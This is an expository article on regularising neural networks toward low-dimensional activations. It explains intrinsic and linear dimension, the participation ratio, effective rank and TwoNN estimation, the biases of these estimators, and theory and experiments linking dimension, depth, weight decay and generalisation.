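# Regularising neural networks toward low-dimensional representations: effects on generalisation, robustness and interpretability

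## What does it mean for activations to lie on a low-dimensional manifold?

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result and passes the new vector to the next layer. The entries of the new vector are the layer's activations, and the whole vector is the layer's representation of the input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, that vector has 4,096 entries for every word or word fragment.

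Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the network on examples, sums up its errors in a single number, the training loss, and changes the weights in small steps that bring the loss down. A large network can usually fit its training examples in many different ways, and these differ in how well the network does on examples it has never met. Researchers call success on new examples generalisation. A regulariser is a term or procedure that they add to training in order to favour some of the fitting solutions over others. In the simplest case training minimises

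total loss = task loss + β · R

where R is a penalty and β sets its strength. The most familiar regularisers penalise large weights. Another family acts on the representations: R is small when the vectors of activations occupy few dimensions or, in methods that pull the opposite way, when they spread over many.

The first kind of penalty is motivated by the observation that data can vary in far fewer ways than they have dimensions. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but nearly every point in that space is meaningless static. If a cup is photographed as it turns on a turntable, only its angle varies, so the photographs trace out a closed curve. Such a curve is a manifold, a shape that looks flat at small scale, as are surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and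 Rügamer, 2026) describes the manifold hypothesis as the claim that many image and text datasets lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The paper adds that the hypothesis is still debated, although many researchers credit it with part of deep learning's success. In a looser version, the data lie on several disconnected manifolds, perhaps one for each class of image, and each may have its own dimension.

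A network's activations inherit this structure. If only the cup's angle varies in the input, the activations can vary only with that angle, however many entries the activation vector has.

### Bending a curve changes one kind of dimension and not the other

"Dimension" can mean either intrinsic dimension or linear dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold, whether or not the manifold is curved. Linear dimension is the number of linearly independent directions needed to span the activation vectors, or to capture most of their variance.

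A circle shows the difference between intrinsic and linear dimension. Every point on the unit circle has the form (cos t, sin t), so the single number t is enough to locate it, and the intrinsic dimension is 1. The linear dimension is 2 because a circle fits in a plane but not in a straight line. Jazayeri and Ostojic use the same example in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), where they call linear dimension "embedding dimension". They point out that a warped ring may need three or more straight directions, even though one angle still locates every point on it.

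The gap can be as wide as one likes. Take the curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt).

The curve closes on itself, and t alone still determines the point. But the point's 2k coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so dropping any one direction loses 1/(2k) of the variance. With k = 50, the curve has intrinsic dimension 1 and linear dimension 100, and dropping any ten of these directions loses a tenth of the variance.

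Curves like this appear in both models and recordings of brain cells. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, analysed models in which each cell responds most to one preferred value of a stimulus and less, along a bell curve, to values farther away. For a circular stimulus, the linear dimension grows as one over the width of the bell, so the curve winds through more directions when the cells are more selective. For a stimulus with D independent features, they proved that the dimension of any flat subspace holding 80% of the variance must grow exponentially with D. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from the cells that track which way a mouse is facing. The cells' joint activity lay around a ring, and position on the ring encoded the heading, but the ring was so twisted that its linear dimension was much larger than one.

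The distinction between linear and intrinsic dimension matters when penalising dimension. A network can lower the linear dimension of the winding curve from 100 to 2 without losing information about the angle t, by unbending the curve into a flat circle. Lowering the intrinsic dimension below 1 would require giving different angles the same vector, which loses information about t.

### Participation ratio and effective rank

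Measures of linear dimension start from the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of entries in the representation varies together across many inputs, after subtracting the mean. Its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the rank, which is of little use on real activations because a direction with tiny variance counts as much as one with large variance. A common alternative is to count how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, such as 80%.

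The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give a participation ratio of 25/17, or about 1.5. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D, so it is 2 for the flat circle and 100 for the winding curve with k = 50. Its maximum is the number of entries in the vector, which it reaches when the variance is the same in every direction (isotropy). Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a very small eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank by one. They also cite a rule of thumb from earlier work that if the ratio is 20, the 20 largest eigenvalues typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

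Effective rank is another soft count. In its usual form one divides each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, computes the entropy of the shares and takes the exponential:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For eigenvalues 4 and 1, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is about 0.50, and the effective rank is about 1.65. Small eigenvalues count for more in the effective rank than in the participation ratio, and the effective rank is never the lower of the two. Some authors put singular values (in effect, the square roots of the eigenvalues) into the formula, which gives 1.89 for the same data, and others use the term for any soft count of dimensions. The threshold method gives 1 for these data at 80% of the variance and 2 at 90%, so a reported dimension is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

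### How TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension

Eigenvalues cannot distinguish the winding curve from a shapeless cloud that fills all 100 directions. Detecting that the curve has only one degree of freedom requires looking at the distances between neighbouring points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), the estimator used most often in work on neural networks.

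The idea rests on how volume grows. In d dimensions the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d. Suppose that the points are scattered at constant density near some chosen point, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from it to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The volume of the ball out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and the second are then independent draws from one exponential distribution. The density cancels when one volume is divided by the other, and what remains is a law for the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ that depends on d alone:

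F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

where F(μ) is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ. Taking logarithms gives −log(1 − F(μ)) = d · log μ, the equation of a straight line through the origin with slope d. The procedure follows directly.

1. Compute the distances between all pairs of representations.
2. For each point, find r₁ and r₂ and form the ratio μ.
3. Sort the ratios, so that the rank of each one, divided by the number of points, estimates F.
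4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ.
5. Fit a line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

Under the same law, log μ has a mean of 1/d, so a quicker way to estimate d is to average the log ratios and take the reciprocal. A mean log ratio of 0.125 implies a dimension of about 8. Schulte and Rügamer treat TwoNN as the two-neighbour case of an older maximum-likelihood estimator that works this way.

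The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.09 in eight dimensions. In high dimensions, the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first, so the estimate depends on very small differences in distance.

Facco and colleagues tested the method on sets of 2,500 artificial points. It estimated a dimension of 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, so curvature had little effect on the estimate. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, it estimated 6.05. When they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios, the estimate rose to 22.16, and they made this trimming part of the method.

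### Why the estimates mislead

As Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension, because a sufficiently wiggly one-dimensional curve can always pass through all of them. Only the distribution that generated the points has a dimension, and every estimate of it depends on assumptions about how smooth the underlying shape is and how evenly the points cover it.

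Sample size distorts both kinds of measure. A hundred points always fit inside a flat space of 99 dimensions, whatever they came from. For the participation ratio Chun and colleagues worked out the size of the bias. Under fairly mild conditions,

1/(measured PR) ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of neurons) + 1/(true PR)

With a true value of 100, a sample of 200 inputs and 1,000 neurons gives an estimate of about 62. They supply a corrected estimator, including a version for when the experimenter has recorded every unit and sampled only the inputs, as is normal with artificial networks. TwoNN also underestimates when the dimension is high. This was well known, but Schulte and Rügamer show that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension increases, up to the sizes found in modern representations.

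Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate, especially at small scales. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat two-dimensional sheet and added very slight noise in 20 further directions. TwoNN gave an estimate of 2 with about 1,000 of the points. The estimate climbed with more points, because the nearest neighbours were then so close together that the noise accounted for much of the distance between them. Both answers are valid, since the cloud is two-dimensional at coarse scale and many-dimensional at fine scale. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range over which it holds steady. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, proposed an alternative called Gride, which compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th, and so probes larger scales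 without discarding data. However, a neighbourhood large enough to outweigh the noise may no longer be flat, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls the noise–curvature dilemma.

Changing the scale can even reverse which of two groups of representations has the higher dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) ran 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition through the language model Qwen3-8B and applied Gride to the representations of the last word. Nouns had a clearly higher dimension in nearly every layer, but they included more than 2,600 different words, compared with about 43 for the prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

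Osman and colleagues explain this by the number of examples per word. Representations of one word in different contexts cluster together. If each word has more examples than the neighbourhood has members, the estimator measures the shape of a single word's cluster. If it has fewer, the neighbourhood includes other words, and the estimator measures how the whole vocabulary is laid out. The change begins when the number of different words equals the number of samples divided by the neighbourhood size, which they confirmed at every scale they tried. With 10,000 samples and a neighbourhood of 128, this threshold is about 78 words. The first comparison therefore measured different quantities for nouns and prepositions, because nouns were well above the threshold and prepositions were mostly below it.

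Schulte and Rügamer raise the most serious objection to estimating the intrinsic dimension of activations. Almost every layer in common use is a Lipschitz function, meaning it stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, and they prove that such a function cannot raise intrinsic dimension. Yet estimates for trained networks usually rise through the early layers before they fall, so at least the rise cannot reflect an increase in true intrinsic dimension. The conflict is even greater for language models, because a finite vocabulary and limited prompt length allow only finitely many representations, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

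*Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2022) had already noted the contradiction, attributed it to estimator error, and argued that trends and comparisons remain informative. Schulte and Rügamer reply that the error cannot be consistent across layers, so comparisons between layers fail too. In their measurements, the estimates rise and fall with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the quantity effective rank is based on. They conclude that the estimates mostly reflect how widely variance is spread across linear directions.

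The theorem is sound, but it concerns the limit of vanishing distance, and experiments work at finite distances. At the scale of the sample, a layer that amplifies faint variations can make a cloud that looked two-dimensional look ten-dimensional, without creating any new degree of freedom. On this reading, a rising estimate describes a real property of the activations, but not the dimension of a manifold. The theorem does not rule out comparing the same layer in two networks trained with and without a regulariser, but it does undermine the habit of treating a TwoNN value as a literal count of the factors a network represents.

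### The same network in different coordinates

The entries of a hidden vector depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating the activation space and building the opposite rotation into the neighbouring weights changes these entries but leaves the network's function exactly the same. A measure that changes under this operation does not measure a property of the function.

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied this test to parallel analysis, a popular way to decide how many components of a covariance matrix to keep. Parallel analysis shuffles each coordinate's values independently across the samples, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed those of the shuffled data. The experiments used five small language models, five rotations of each, and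 passages from three question-answering datasets. Rotation preserves the eigenvalues of the activations, and in the cleanest version of the experiment they stayed the same to within rounding error, but the number of retained components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. Repeating the analysis on unrotated activations with new random shuffles changed the number for only 74.

Rotating the axes can change the count because of the shuffled baseline. If all the variance lies along one coordinate axis, shuffling leaves that variance intact, so the real eigenvalue does not exceed the shuffled one and the count is zero. Rotating the axes so that this direction is spread over several coordinates raises the count to one, given enough samples. In Karasan's main experiment the changes were mostly small, with a median of 2 components against typical counts near 39. But the counts fed into a score that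 classified whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, and in the median comparison 26% of those classifications flipped. Two alternative scores, one of which uses the smallest set of directions that holds 90% of the variance, changed by less than one part in ten million and separated the passages about as well.

Karasan did not test the participation ratio, effective rank or TwoNN, but rotating the activations does not change any of them. The first two depend only on eigenvalues and TwoNN depends only on distances, and a rotation preserves both. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, lists invariance to rotation among the properties that any sensible estimator should have, along with invariance to translation and uniform scaling.

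Some networks can also stretch a single axis of their activations without changing the function they compute. If units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights preserves the function but quadruples the unit's variance. If two uncorrelated units began with variances of 4 and 1, doubling the second makes both variances 4 and raises the participation ratio from about 1.5 to 2. The intrinsic dimension does not change, though a TwoNN estimate from a limited sample may shift, because the stretch can change which points are nearest neighbours. Training can therefore reduce a penalty on linear dimension by shrinking some coordinates and scaling them back up in later layers.

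### Smoothness, dimension and shape

Research on regularisation and manifolds has at least three aims, and arguments for one are often mistaken for arguments for another. The example of the cup on its turntable is enough to distinguish the aims.

One aim is for the network's output to vary smoothly along the data manifold, so that it changes only slightly when the cup turns slightly. A suitable penalty would be the average squared rate of change of the output with respect to the angle. This penalty constrains the function the network computes but not its hidden representation. The representation may still be the winding curve with its 100 directions, because if the output is just the first entry, cos t, it varies smoothly with the angle.

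Lowering the dimension of the representation is a separate aim from making the function smooth, and neither guarantees the other. For example, a hidden layer that arranges the photographs in a flat circle has linear dimension 2, but later layers can still use it to compute cos 50t, which oscillates 50 times in one turn of the cup.

Someone who knows that the cup's angle is circular may also want the representation to be a circle, with equal turns of the cup covering equal distances. A penalty on dimension does not ensure this and may work against it. Projecting the circle onto a line, by keeping cos t and dropping sin t, cuts the linear dimension from 2 to 1, but it also gives the angles t and −t the same vector. A penalty on departures from a circle would discourage this projection. More generally, a penalty based on a target shape would allow as many dimensions as the shape needs, which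 for a sphere or a torus is more than a dimension penalty would leave if nothing opposed it.

Constraining a layer's weights is different from constraining its activations. If the weight matrix has rank r, its products with the inputs lie in an r-dimensional linear subspace, but the nonlinear function that follows can bend them so that they span many more dimensions. Conversely, a full-rank weight matrix does not raise the dimension of its input. The identity matrix, for example, has full rank and maps a circle to itself. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights and has no term for the activations, so it does not guarantee any effect on their dimension, and any effect has to be measured. Hadfield gives one of the few exact results that connect the dimensions of weights and activations, for large random matrices of data and weights with heavy-tailed spectra and a measure of dimension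 derived from TwoNN. When each dimension is expressed as a fraction of its maximum, the fraction for the layer's output before any nonlinearity is at least the product of the fractions for the data and the weights, and at most the smaller of the two. If both are one half, the output's fraction can be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

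## Why might lower dimension help a network generalise?

A network can predict well at a new input only if it has trained on similar ones, and the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. At a spacing of 0.1, covering a line of length 1 takes about 10 points, a unit square about 100, and a 20-dimensional unit cube about 10²⁰.

Statisticians have turned this count into a rate. Suppose that each label is f(x) plus noise, where x has d coordinates and f is the unknown target function. A simple method cuts the space into cells of width h and predicts, in each cell, the average label of the training examples there. If the slope of f is bounded, its values within a cell differ by at most a multiple of h, which contributes a squared error proportional to h². Each cell holds about n·h^d of the n examples, so averaging leaves noise with a variance proportional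 to 1/(n·h^d). Narrower cells reduce the error from the slope but contain fewer examples to average. The total is smallest when the two errors are about equal, at h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the squared error is then proportional to n^(−2/(2+d)). If f has smoothness s, meaning roughly that its first s derivatives are bounded, fitting a polynomial in each cell does better, and the rate becomes

squared error ∝ n^(−2s/(2s+d))

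No method has a better rate on the hardest functions of smoothness s.

Under this formula, halving the error takes 2^(1 + d/(2s)) times as much data. With s = 1, that is 4 times as much when d = 2 and 2,048 times as much when d = 20. A 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and setting d to that value gives a factor with more than 22,000 digits. Greater smoothness offsets higher dimension because the factor depends only on the ratio d/s, so a target with s = 10 in 20 dimensions again needs only 4 times as much data.

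If the inputs lie on a manifold, d can be the manifold's dimension instead of the number of pixels, because only the cells that contain data matter. *Nonparametric regression on low-dimensional manifolds using deep ReLU networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that deep networks can reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. (ReLU units pass on only positive inputs.) The proof constructs a network that identifies which patch of the manifold an input lies on, projects the patch onto a d-dimensional plane and approximates the target there. The number of pixels, D, appears only in the constants and in an extra error term of order D/n.

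The theorem assumes that the inputs lie exactly on a smooth manifold, that the target is smooth, and that the network's size suits n, s and d. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss among networks with a limited number of nonzero weights, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The rate is not special to neural networks. Chen and colleagues list older methods that adapt to a manifold in the same way, including nearest-neighbour and kernel regression, so the rate alone cannot explain why networks do better than those methods on images.

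The data need not lie exactly on a manifold, as long as they are low-dimensional at the scale that n examples can resolve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, count how many small cubes it takes to cover all but a tiny fraction of the data's probability. If the count grows as r^(−p) when the cubes' side r shrinks, p replaces d in the error bound. In one of their examples, a Gaussian cloud has some variance in every direction, so its intrinsic dimension equals that of the space around it. But if the variances fall off exponentially from one direction to the next, p grows only as the square root of log n.

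Rates alone are a poor guide to actual sample sizes, however, because the constants can be enormous. Labate and Shi (2024), in *Low dimensional approximation and generalization of multivariate functions on smooth manifolds*, removed the number of pixels from the constants but replaced d in the exponent with an "effective dimension". For a d-dimensional sphere, this is about 19,872 times d, which exceeds the 150,528 numbers in the photograph once the sphere has eight or more dimensions. Labate and Shi think the factor can be improved, but as it stands the bound is useful only when the surrounding space has vastly more dimensions than the manifold.

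### Testing the prediction on images

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested whether image data of lower dimension are easier to learn. They estimated dimension with a maximum-likelihood method whose two-neighbour case is TwoNN. Depending on how many neighbours they used, they obtained 7 to 13 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 13 to 26 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

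The estimator was tested on images of known dimension made with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. Holding all but ten of the numbers at zero limits the pictures to at most ten dimensions, and for pictures of basenji dogs the estimates came out near 10. At higher dimensions the estimates levelled off. With 10,000 pictures and three neighbours, the estimator gave 16 for 32 free numbers and 20 for both 64 and 128, so the figure for ImageNet may be too low. Estimates also varied widely between methods. For CIFAR-10, the maximum-likelihood method gave 21 with five neighbours and three other methods gave 7, 11 and 96, all far below the number of pixels.

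In their main experiment, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds by varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers, and trained a standard 18-layer classifier (ResNet-18) to tell the breeds apart. They trained it on increasingly large samples, each time until it fitted every training example, and measured its error on 1,700 test pictures. The network needed more training examples to reach a given test error when more numbers varied. With 128 numbers varying, changing the picture size between 16 × 16 and 256 × 256 pixels had little or no effect on how many examples it needed.

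The pattern mostly held on real images. For pairs of classes from four datasets, all resized to 32 × 32 pixels, the number of examples needed generally rose with the estimated dimension, though some of the curves crossed when samples were small. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 along 256 to 2,560 directions raised the estimated dimension from about 20 to 136, and the number of examples needed mostly rose with it. Applying more kinds of transformation, such as rotation and scaling, to pictures of letters had the same effect.

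These results support the direction of the prediction but do not test the exponent. The experiments also changed more than dimension. Adding noise raises the dimension but also hides the object, and freeing more of BigGAN's inputs makes the pictures more varied, which may complicate the boundary between the breeds. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension is one of several properties of real data that affect how many examples a network needs.

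### What the argument leaves out

The theorems and experiments concern the dimension of the inputs, which a regulariser cannot change. The argument applies to a regulariser only if the target depends on fewer quantities than vary in the data. Suppose that photographs vary in 20 independent ways, such as lighting, background and pose, but the correct output depends on only two of them. Someone who knew which two could discard the other 18 and would then need 4 times as much data to halve the error (with s = 1), instead of 2,048 times as much. With a regulariser, the network must still learn which two matter from the same examples, because a penalty on dimension favours discarding quantities without specifying which ones.

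Some theory links generalisation to a property that training can change. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) proves bounds that tighten when the weight matrices are close to low rank. The intuition is that a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can have a million degrees of freedom, but only 19,900 if its rank is 10. But these bounds concern weights, and low-rank weights do not guarantee low-dimensional activations.

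Low dimension on the training set can also come from memorisation. Suppose someone assigns the labels "cat" and "dog" to photographs by coin toss. A large enough network can memorise every label, and its last hidden layer can give one vector to all the training photographs labelled "cat" and another to all those labelled "dog". The training representations then consist of two points, with intrinsic dimension 0 and linear dimension 1, yet the network does no better than chance on new photographs. This geometry is plausible because trained classifiers tend to shrink each class toward a point, a pattern known as neural collapse. The memorisation is plausible too, since Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained eight-layer networks to zero error on random data, as Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) recall in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*.

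For this reason Huh and colleagues measure effective rank on held-out inputs. They expect a network that has only memorised its examples to scatter new inputs in many directions, which would raise the rank. But the rank is informative only alongside accuracy, since a network that gives every input the same vector has dimension 0 everywhere and is useless.

### Fewer dimensions can mean a steeper function

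In *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, Jacot (2023) explains what is lost when a network fits its data through too few dimensions. He studies deep, fully connected networks trained with weight decay, and considers the smallest sum of squared weights that an L-layer network needs to compute a given function f. Weight decay in effect penalises f by this amount.

For linear networks the cost has an exact formula. To pass a signal along one direction with a total gain of g, each layer can apply a gain of g^(1/L), at a cost of g^(2/L) in squared weight, so the direction costs L·g^(2/L) in all. When L is large, this is approximately

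L + 2 log g

Keeping a direction therefore adds about L to the penalty, whereas amplifying it adds only a term logarithmic in the gain. In a 20-layer network, two directions with a gain of 1 add 40 to the penalty, and one direction with a gain of 100 adds about 32. In a 5-layer network, the figures are 10 and 32. Greater depth thus increases the penalty on extra dimensions relative to the penalty on high gain.

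Jacot derives a similar expansion for nonlinear networks:

cost ≈ L · (dimension term) + (regularity term)

He conjectures, with partial proofs, that the dimension term equals the "bottleneck rank", the smallest k for which f can map its inputs to k numbers and compute its output from them. The regularity term is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the function's nonzero gains at each typical input, so it is large if f is steep at any of these inputs. He proves that almost every hidden layer has a linear dimension of about k when the network is close to the lowest cost and the loss meets a further condition on how sharply it curves. Weight decay therefore lowers the dimension of the activations in this setting.

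Any training set, though, can be fitted with a one-dimensional representation. The network sends each example to its own position on a line and then maps the line to the required outputs. If the correct outputs vary in two dimensions, the image of the line has to wind through a surface to reach them all. With N points spread over a square, this curve is about √N long, so the map has to stretch the line by about that much, and nearby positions can lead to very different outputs. The fit's regularity term grows as log N when the outputs vary in two dimensions, and as 2(1 − 1/k) · log N when they vary in k dimensions.

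By a rough calculation, this growth rules out such fits only when the dataset is very large. With two-dimensional outputs, dropping a dimension lowers the penalty by about L, the number of layers, and raises it by about log N, where N is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, the winding curve therefore has the lower penalty in a 20-layer network unless N exceeds e²⁰, or about 485 million. Yet Jacot never saw training arrive at such a curve. His other explanation is that these solutions sit in narrow valleys of the loss, where gradient descent with large steps cannot settle. He supports this with a theorem for k = 1, but leaves open why training avoids fits whose dimension is intermediate but still too low.

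Using too few dimensions is a more serious error than using too many. A function with too many dimensions can approximate the right one arbitrarily closely, but a function with too few has to be extremely steep to fit the data at all. A regulariser that penalises dimension without limiting steepness therefore accounts for only one side of the trade-off between them, and setting its strength too high is riskier than setting it too low.

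When a representation has the right dimension, it keeps the information the task needs and discards the rest. Jacot trained a 25-layer network on a task with high-dimensional inputs whose correct outputs depended, apart from slight noise, on only two summary numbers. After training, the weight matrices in the middle of the network had two large singular values, and inputs that shared the two summary numbers received nearly the same representation. The experiment shows that a deep network trained with weight decay can find the relevant quantities without a separate penalty on dimension, although the task was designed to have a clear low-dimensional solution.

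### Ordinary training already lowers the rank

Multiplying matrices tends to concentrate variance in a few directions. If each of ten layers doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged, the first ends up 1,024 times as large as the second. Huh and colleagues found this tendency in untrained networks. They drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and measured the effective rank of the representations of 256 random inputs. Deeper networks had lower effective ranks, with or without nonlinear functions between the layers.

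Huh and colleagues found that deeper networks had lower effective ranks even after training on a regression task where every network reached zero training error. The same bias appeared with several optimisers, including random search, which suggests that it comes from the way layers multiply and not only from gradient descent. The researchers conjecture that low-rank solutions occupy a larger share of the possible weights in a deep network. To exploit this, they replaced single weight matrices with products of several matrices, which does not expand the set of functions the network can represent, and reported better generalisation on CIFAR and ImageNet.

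Depth can also lower the rank too far. In the regression experiment, networks of 4 and 8 layers did better on held-out data than shallower or deeper ones. In another test, networks were trained to fit linear functions with ranks from 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted them perfectly, but deeper ones had a higher training loss, especially when the function's rank was high. Huh and colleagues tried a wide range of settings but could not rule out a failure of optimisation.

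Researchers have not yet settled how much of the low rank comes from depth and how much from weight decay. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* gives the clearest case for weight decay. In a deep linear network with L layers, limiting the squared weights amounts to limiting the sum of the singular values of the product of the weight matrices, each raised to the power 2/L. As L grows, every nonzero singular value counts nearly the same, so the sum approaches the rank. *Dynamics in deep classifiers trained with the square loss* proves that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay is biased toward low-rank weights, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the proofs in this area concern idealised settings. The strength of the decay also matters. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compared weight decay of 0.001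 with two smaller values and with none on a regression dataset. Only 0.001 brought the features into alignment with the weights, an effect the paper links to low-rank weights.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows that depth alone can create a bias toward low rank, without weight decay. The paper analyses a simplified classifier, a stack of L matrices with freely adjustable inputs. If every matrix has the same total size, spread equally over r directions, the size of the stack's output is proportional to r^(−L/2), so a lower rank gives a larger output. With ten classes and L = 4, a rank-2 solution produces outputs about 20 times as large as those of the rank-9 solution that spreads the classes as far apart in angle as possible. Larger outputs mean more confident predictions and a lower training loss. But the rank-2 solution crowds the ten classes around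 a circle, with less separation between them, and Garrod and colleagues suggest that it may generalise worse.

Other features of ordinary training work against low rank. Garrod and colleagues prove that greater width pushes randomly initialised networks toward higher-rank solutions early in training. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) cites Daneshmand and colleagues (2020), who found that rank collapsed with depth in untrained networks and that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, prevented the collapse.

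Trained networks often have a higher rank than they need. *Neural Rank Collapse* cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues (2024) that removing up to 99% of the singular values from linear layers of large language models can leave their reasoning unharmed, and sometimes improves it. An explicit penalty may add little to what depth and weight decay already do, so a fair test has to compare it with a baseline whose weight decay is well tuned. The penalty could help most where ordinary training stops at too high a rank. Jacot often found such solutions in his experiments, and was less sure how to avoid them than how to avoid fits with too few dimensions.

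## Can the dimension of a manifold be penalised directly?

Gradient descent can lower a penalty only if the penalty changes gradually with the weights. Dimension is a whole number, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same and otherwise makes it jump. Researchers therefore penalise smoother quantities that stand in for dimension, but most of these can also fall while the dimension stays the same, for example when all the activations shrink uniformly.

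### Penalising differences between neighbours

One such quantity began as a penalty on a learner's output. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, wanted to make use of unlabelled examples, which are usually easier to collect than labelled ones. They assumed that two inputs that lie close together along the data manifold have similar probabilities of each label. Their penalty pushes the fitted function f to follow the same rule:

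R = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

The sum runs over all pairs of the n examples, labelled or not. The weight Wᵢⱼ is large for near neighbours and falls toward zero with distance. Two neighbours with a weight of 0.9 and outputs that differ by 2 contribute 3.6 to the sum, while a distant pair with a weight of 0.01 and the same difference contributes 0.04. The examples and weights form a graph, and the sum is called the graph-Laplacian penalty because it equals 2fᵀLf, where f is the vector of outputs and L is the graph Laplacian, the diagonal matrix of W's row sums minus W.

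Under certain conditions, as the number of examples grows, the penalty approaches the average squared rate of change of f along the manifold, up to a scale factor. Computing the penalty does not require the manifold's coordinates, such as the angle of the cup on its turntable.

Unlabelled examples can change which solution looks simplest. With one positive and one negative example, a straight line between them is the natural boundary, but Belkin and colleagues show a layout of unlabelled points that makes a circular one more natural. Niyogi later proved in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2013) that on some problems no learner can do well from labelled examples alone, while a learner that knows the manifold or learns it from unlabelled examples needs relatively few labels. The benefit depends on labels varying smoothly along the manifold. Belkin and colleagues also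 kept a conventional penalty on the complexity of f in the whole input space, partly because this assumption can fail and partly because a finite sample does not determine the manifold.

The graph-Laplacian penalty constrains only the output, so it does not itself lower the dimension of representations. Applying it to the hidden layer would favour the flat circle over the winding curve with 100 linear dimensions, because at equal total variance the winding curve's average squared rate of change is about 860 times the circle's. But dividing all the activations by 10 would also cut the penalty a hundredfold, without changing the linear or intrinsic dimension.

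### Penalising derivatives

A penalty can also act on derivatives directly, without a neighbour graph. In tangent propagation (Simard and colleagues, 1992), a person specifies directions in which the output should not change, such as the direction in which an image moves when it rotates slightly. The penalty is the squared derivative of the output along those directions. An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input as a hidden vector and then decodes the vector to reconstruct the input. The contractive autoencoder (Rifai and colleagues, 2011) penalises the hidden vector's sensitivity to every direction of the input at once, so nobody has to specify directions.

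That sensitivity depends on the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Its singular values are the factors by which the encoder scales small movements of the input in perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero singular values is the number of independent directions in which the hidden vector can move locally. The contractive penalty is the sum of the squared singular values, so values of 1 and 1 give the same penalty as √2 and 0, even though the second pair has one dimension fewer.

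The sum of the unsquared gains, called the nuclear norm, does distinguish the two cases, since it is 2 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. In *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) call it the tightest convex approximation to rank, but its computational demands had kept it out of most deep learning. For a function that maps one 1024 × 1024 colour image to another, the Jacobian alone would occupy nearly 40 terabytes.

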